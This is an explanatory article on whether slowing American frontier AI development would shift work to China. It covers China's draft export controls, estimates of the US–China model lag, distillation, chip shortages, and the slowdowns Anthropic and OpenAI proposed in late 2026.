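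*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, takes the quick reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar models were available elsewhere. Competition may have added to the pressure on officials, but Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the risks, and Anthropic had changed its safeguards in the meantime. The reversal is at least as consistent with the government having gotten some of what it wanted.

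### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would restrict. Companies would need a licence to export 26 of them and could not export the other 14. Much of the draft concerns AI. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, reports that companies would need a licence to export a model that crossed any of three thresholds.

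| Threshold in the draft | Chinese models it covered in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ computing operations in training | None of those released; the largest had used about a fifth of that |
| At least 2 trillion parameters (weights) | Four since mid-2024, including Kimi K3 |
| Among the world's ten best on a major ranking | Unclear, and potentially many |

The first threshold is the number the Biden administration used for closed models in 2025. The second matters more for now. Chinese developers have fewer chips than American ones, so they often build very large models that use only a small part of their weights for each piece of text. These models need less computing, so they can have trillions of weights and still be far below the first threshold. A developer could avoid the second by stopping just short of 2 trillion weights. The third would be harder to avoid, because the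 ranking could be based on overall performance, safety, efficiency or how much people use the model.

The licence would cover a model's weights and private material such as training methods and source code, but not technology that is already public. Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 could therefore keep using it, but its developer might need permission to publish a successor.

The draft did not make clear when publishing a model counts as exporting it. Comments closed on 15 November, but one part of the announcement took effect immediately. From 16 October, companies had to register before selling any listed technology abroad, licensing it to foreigners or transferring control of it to them. The ministry could add other cases. The ministry's form also covered exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk. None of the named cases clearly covers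 a foreigner who sends requests to a model on a Chinese server, which is the kind of access the American order had restricted.

The rule on transferring control responds to the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. In December 2025, Manus agreed to be bought by the American company Meta, and Chinese regulators made the companies reverse the deal. Under the draft, moving to Singapore would not free a company from Chinese export law. This would block one of the usual ways that work is displaced, in which a company takes its staff and technology to a friendlier country.

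### Why Chinese controls affect where work can go

People who argue that American restrictions would push AI work abroad often assume that foreigners can use Chinese weights instead. Rio's model depended on them, and so do national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. If China withheld its largest new models, these projects would keep the weights they already have, but those would become outdated as better models appeared. American stem cell scientists had a similar problem after 2001 as their approved cell lines aged.

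Developers in these countries would have to pay for more of the training themselves or rely on models hosted in the United States or China. Few could afford frontier training, and users of a hosted model are exposed to orders like the one Anthropic received. Restrictions in both the United States and China would therefore make it harder for work to move to a third country, even though the two governments had not agreed on a common policy.

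The draft would do much less to prevent work from moving to China itself, because it restricts what leaves the country but lets Chinese companies keep training larger models at home. If an American restriction slowed Anthropic or OpenAI, their Chinese competitors could still try to catch up, and the Chinese government could decide which foreigners got the results.

In the short term, the draft could even make more powerful weights available. It exempts technology that is already public, so a company with a large model nearly ready had good reason to publish the weights before the rule became final.

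## How much AI work would move if frontier developers slowed down?

If American frontier developers slowed down, Chinese developers would probably gain ground, but they might slow down too, because much of their progress depends on American models and chips. ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that Chinese developers were six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. The estimate is rough, and the slowdowns that American companies had begun by then were too small and too recent to test it.

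### The case against a pause

Opponents of an AI pause argue that it would shift the work to less careful people. In the strongest version of this argument, a pause would almost certainly leave out some countries, because each country has much to gain by refusing to join, or by joining and continuing in secret. The researchers who worry least about safety would have the most reason to work for companies in those countries, and some could do so remotely. Other companies could secretly train models on computers abroad. Governments outside the pause would invest more while they had the chance.

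On this view, a pause would also get harder to maintain. Secret training would become easier every year because chips keep getting cheaper, and progress abroad would increase the pressure to end the pause early. If the pause ended suddenly, developers could start using several years' worth of better chips at once, and capabilities might jump too fast for anyone to find and fix the problems.

American politicians made a shorter version of the argument in 2026, mostly about China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, the former White House adviser, saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* in the Chinese state newspaper Global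 Times.

Some supporters of a slowdown accept part of this. Channels Television's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that a real pause would require companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify. Anthropic thought this would be harder than nuclear arms control because AI training is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

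American companies have also cited competition with China to argue against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The argument could still be right, but the companies' interest in avoiding regulation is a reason to ask for evidence that Chinese developers would do more if American ones slowed down.

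### What happens to a six-month lead

Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese one and both are improving at the same speed. The American developer then works at half speed for a year. The table measures progress in months at normal speed, counted from the Chinese developer's starting point.

| After one year | American developer | Chinese developer | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
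| No slowdown | 18 | 12 | 6 months |
| American halves its speed, Chinese speed unchanged | 12 | 12 | None |
| American halves its speed, Chinese speed falls by a quarter | 12 | 9 | 3 months |

If the Chinese developer's speed doesn't change, the lead disappears but no work moves, so the leakage rate is zero. If the Chinese developer slows down because it has less American work to follow, the rate is negative. For example, the American developer might lose six months of progress and the Chinese one three.

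Real displacement would require the Chinese developer to speed up, perhaps because it hired American researchers or won American customers. If it made 14 months of progress instead of 12, the leakage rate would be 2/6, or 33%, and the developer would end the year two months ahead.

In both of the table's slowdown cases, the frontier is six months less advanced than it would have been. Both therefore delay the first dangerous model, whoever builds it, by the same amount of time, but they differ greatly for someone who mainly worries about China getting there first.

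How much time a country can gain by slowing down depends largely on how long its lead is and whether the follower also slows. If the Chinese developer never slows, it takes the lead after a year and sets the frontier from then on. The American slowdown can therefore delay the frontier by no more than the original six-month lead, however long the slowdown lasts. If the Chinese developer stays a quarter slower than its normal pace, the two don't draw level until the end of the second year, when the frontier is a full year behind where it would have been.

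### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI's estimate that American models lead Chinese ones by an average of seven months is the best starting point, because it covers many models and doesn't depend on one recent release. ChinaTalk estimates that this figure understates the lead by about two months. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

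The length of a lag can depend heavily on the starting date, as it does for Claude Mythos. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* mentions a forecast by the think tank IAPS that a Chinese company will match Mythos by February 2027. If the forecast is right, the lag is eight months counted from June and a year counted from February.

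In November, several reports suggested that the gap was growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as a result of tighter chip rules and better defences against copying. It also cites an Epoch AI comparison that put China's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, about the same as Epoch AI's earlier average.

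At the other extreme, Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* claims that the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three. The *Global Times* points to the Stanford AI Index, which found a performance difference of only 2.7%. That difference can't be converted directly into months, because a few points may take a long time to gain, especially near the top of a test.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
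|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with the frontier, by release date | 7 months on average |
| ChinaTalk | The same, allowing for unreleased American models | About 9 months |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models with the frontier, September 2026 | 3–6 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese models with Western ones, forecast | Up to 9 months |
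| Asia Society | Chinese frontier models with American ones | 2–3 months |

Opinion has also swung with each major release. A ChinaTalk analyst says in *Kimi and Xi* that the United States had seemed to be pulling further ahead in the months before Kimi K3 appeared in July, and that the model left everyone in American AI "a little bit afraid".

Some of these figures describe Chinese models and others describe open-weight ones, and reports often confuse the two. Tom's Hardware presents Mozilla's range for open-weight models as the gap between East and West. The confusion matters little for the top models, because the best Chinese model in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was also the best open-weight one. But Alibaba's large Qwen 4 is Chinese and closed, and Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model that scores the same as one of Alibaba's smaller open models, comes from the American company Thinking Machines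 Lab.

The lag of open-weight models indicates when anyone, including a criminal, can run a model of a given ability, while the lag of Chinese models indicates how soon a Chinese company could take the lead if frontier developers slowed down. The two lags could diverge if China adopts its draft export controls and its developers have to keep their largest models private.

### What Chinese developers gain by following

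Fast following means advancing by using a leader's published ideas, proven methods and model outputs. Its best-known form is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. ChinaTalk uses the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind others, because followers also benefit in other ways. A company that waits a few months can buy the same training data or practice tasks far more cheaply, and it can skip methods that have already failed for others. Some companies may also benefit from stolen secrets.

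ChinaTalk's estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese developers comes mainly from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute calculated that the leading American developers had about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Using limited evidence, such as distillation experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, it then estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. The remaining lead is close to the lag that Epoch AI observed.

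A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same, the calculation implies that each adds about three and a quarter months to the lead. An American developer that gave up half its computing power would lose about that much of its lead. This is one reason ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American computing would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

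The result depends heavily on the figure of 16. Epoch AI's data on computing power imply a ratio of only five for the two countries as a whole. By the same rule, a fivefold advantage gives a lead of about seven and a half months. That is roughly the current lag, so fast following would explain almost none of it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the fivefold ratio in an earlier estimate and expected a lag of three to six months. The higher ratio is probably better here because companies, not countries, train models.

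Chinese developers might also be making up the difference through their own skill at using chips efficiently, in which case an American slowdown wouldn't slow them much. ChinaTalk doubts that they are more efficient, because American companies can run more experiments and can also use any efficient method that a Chinese company publishes. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly finds no strong evidence in DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 that Chinese developers are more efficient.

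There is direct evidence of large-scale distillation, though much of it comes from American companies with an interest in stopping the practice. Anthropic disclosed in February that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, and in September it reported that Alibaba alone had collected 151 million. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. The exchange counts also don't measure how much distillation improved the resulting models.

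American companies are now making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data others can collect by 90% to 99%. But Chinese resellers still offer access to Claude, and anyone who uses it for programming can see the code it writes and the steps it takes, even if its reasoning is hidden.

If these defences work, the Chinese lag should grow towards 13 months whether or not American developers slow down, giving Americans more time to spend on safety. But Chinese developers would then depend less on new American models, so an American slowdown would slow them less. The case for slowing down therefore can't include the full benefit of both a longer lead and slower Chinese progress.

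A follower also wouldn't slow down immediately. A developer seven months behind still has American models and methods left to match, so the quarter-speed reduction in the example might not start until well into the year. The leader doesn't have to be American either. According to AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, people in the industry say that other Chinese companies keep up partly by building on the models DeepSeek publishes. If DeepSeek could keep improving without American help, the others could follow it instead.

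ChinaTalk's argument is stronger for a delay in releasing models than for a slowdown in training. Suppose American companies keep developing models at full speed but hold each one back for an extra six months. Chinese companies would have nothing new to distil for about six months, while the American companies' private models would keep improving. The real gap might stay the same or grow, although Chinese models would seem to the public to be catching up. Because holding models back would not slow development inside the companies, it would mainly help with the risks of public misuse.

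*America First*, a newsletter essay, points out that people who make the usual argument against a pause, that China would overtake the United States, often also say that China has advanced by copying American models. If copying matters as much as they say, slowing American models alone might slow progress everywhere. The evidence seems good enough to expect some effect, but not to say whether Chinese developers would slow by a tenth, a quarter or a half.

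### Could Chinese developers absorb the work?

Frontier training needs many chips, and Chinese companies already have too few. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power comes from remote access to machines outside the country, and another fifth from smuggled chips.

In late 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, and Alibaba's chief executive said its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases. Data centres elsewhere in Asia have spare capacity, which suggests that, at least at first, the rules stopped some Chinese training rather than shifting it to other customers.

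The biggest Chinese companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, but smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai lose money and have to keep releasing models to attract investment. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. So they could not easily pay for the work that American companies gave up, even if the chips were available to them.

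Chinese chips are improving but still far behind. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin can perform 50 quadrillion when running models. Only a fifth of the advanced memory that the Chinese company CXMT produces is usable.

Middlemen may be able to get around the new rules by renting computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan, and Chinese companies may get Nvidia chips stored in Hong Kong. At three and a quarter months per doubling of computing power, Chinese developers would fall back by only a little over a month if they lost a quarter of theirs, and by just under three months if they lost the smuggled chips too.

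But the same rule makes it hard for them to speed up. To gain three months on their existing path, Chinese developers would have to double their computing power while they are struggling to keep what they have. The shortage is therefore a better reason to doubt that they would take over American work than to expect them to stop their own. If it continues, some work could even move out of China. A Shanghai investor told the *Hindustan Times* that engineers might leave the country to follow the computing power.

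China may also slow down for its own reasons. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while officials wrote rules for generative AI. The rules mainly covered political content, and they delayed releases but not necessarily training. Still, the delay is a reason not to assume that China will always choose speed.

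### The slowdowns of late 2026

Most proposals from American developers were much milder than a pause. In September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. He thought even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wanted tighter chip controls and action against distillation, so that China could not overtake the United States in the meantime.

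OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a different proposal on 22 November. He suggested that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and not exceed them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would partly use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better:

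- GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91.
- At about 0.76, a model began solving open problems in mathematics.
- OpenAI expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea, but reportedly no other developer had agreed to it.

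The proposal could also displace work within companies. Pachocki acknowledges that a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer without its perplexity falling. A company that reached the limit could therefore move staff and chips from basic training to improving reasoning. He recommends other measurements as well, but the more measurements a limit includes, the harder it will be for competitors to agree on it.

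Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but calls for a slowdown. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Smaller experiments continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

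The company also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI should become.

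Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Anthropic had begun it | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | Anthropic was trying it | About 2 weeks before AI can do all AI research, 4 weeks before it can do nearly all office work |
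| 60–90-day wait | Amodei had proposed it as law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

A six-week delay probably gains only a few days because research continues during it, so the next training run can start with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay and says the figures for the waiting periods are very uncertain. They assume that developers keep to the waiting periods throughout, and that the longer one starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

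If these estimates are roughly right, none of the measures would use up a lead of six or seven months, even if Chinese developers didn't slow down. Opponents who say that any slowdown would hand the lead to China therefore seem to be wrong about these measures. But Lifland thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations, and resume it slowly if they failed. The case against acting alone is much stronger for a slowdown lasting many years.

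### Did staff, money or projects move?

The clearest movement was inside Anthropic. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to work on alignment, security and monitoring. More than 100 others were to follow, including some senior team leaders. This shifts work from making models more capable to making them safer, which is what a slowdown is meant to do. There were no reports that Anthropic's researchers had left for Chinese companies or less cautious American ones, but this is weak evidence because only a few days had passed.

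Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but the rise is probably weak evidence about the slowdown. Tech Trenches points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month when it filed to sell shares in October, and that index funds had to buy the shares on the day of the essay. The company raised $81 billion after that disclosure, so the prospect of a short delay clearly didn't cut it off from funding.

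Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic still released the products it could sell that autumn. The company released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If the delay is real, it will affect what Anthropic can offer in 2027, so customers had no reason to leave yet.

The work would also be more likely to go to another American company than to a Chinese one, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei has written that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. If so, Anthropic's competitors caught up, but they may only have been doing work they had already planned.

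METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Even if Anthropic halved its speed, it would still be advancing about as fast as it was in late 2025.

It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic's delay moved any work to China. Chinese developers lost access to much of their rented computing power at about the same time, and American companies were strengthening their defences against distillation. If the gap between American and Chinese models changes in 2027, any of these could be the reason.
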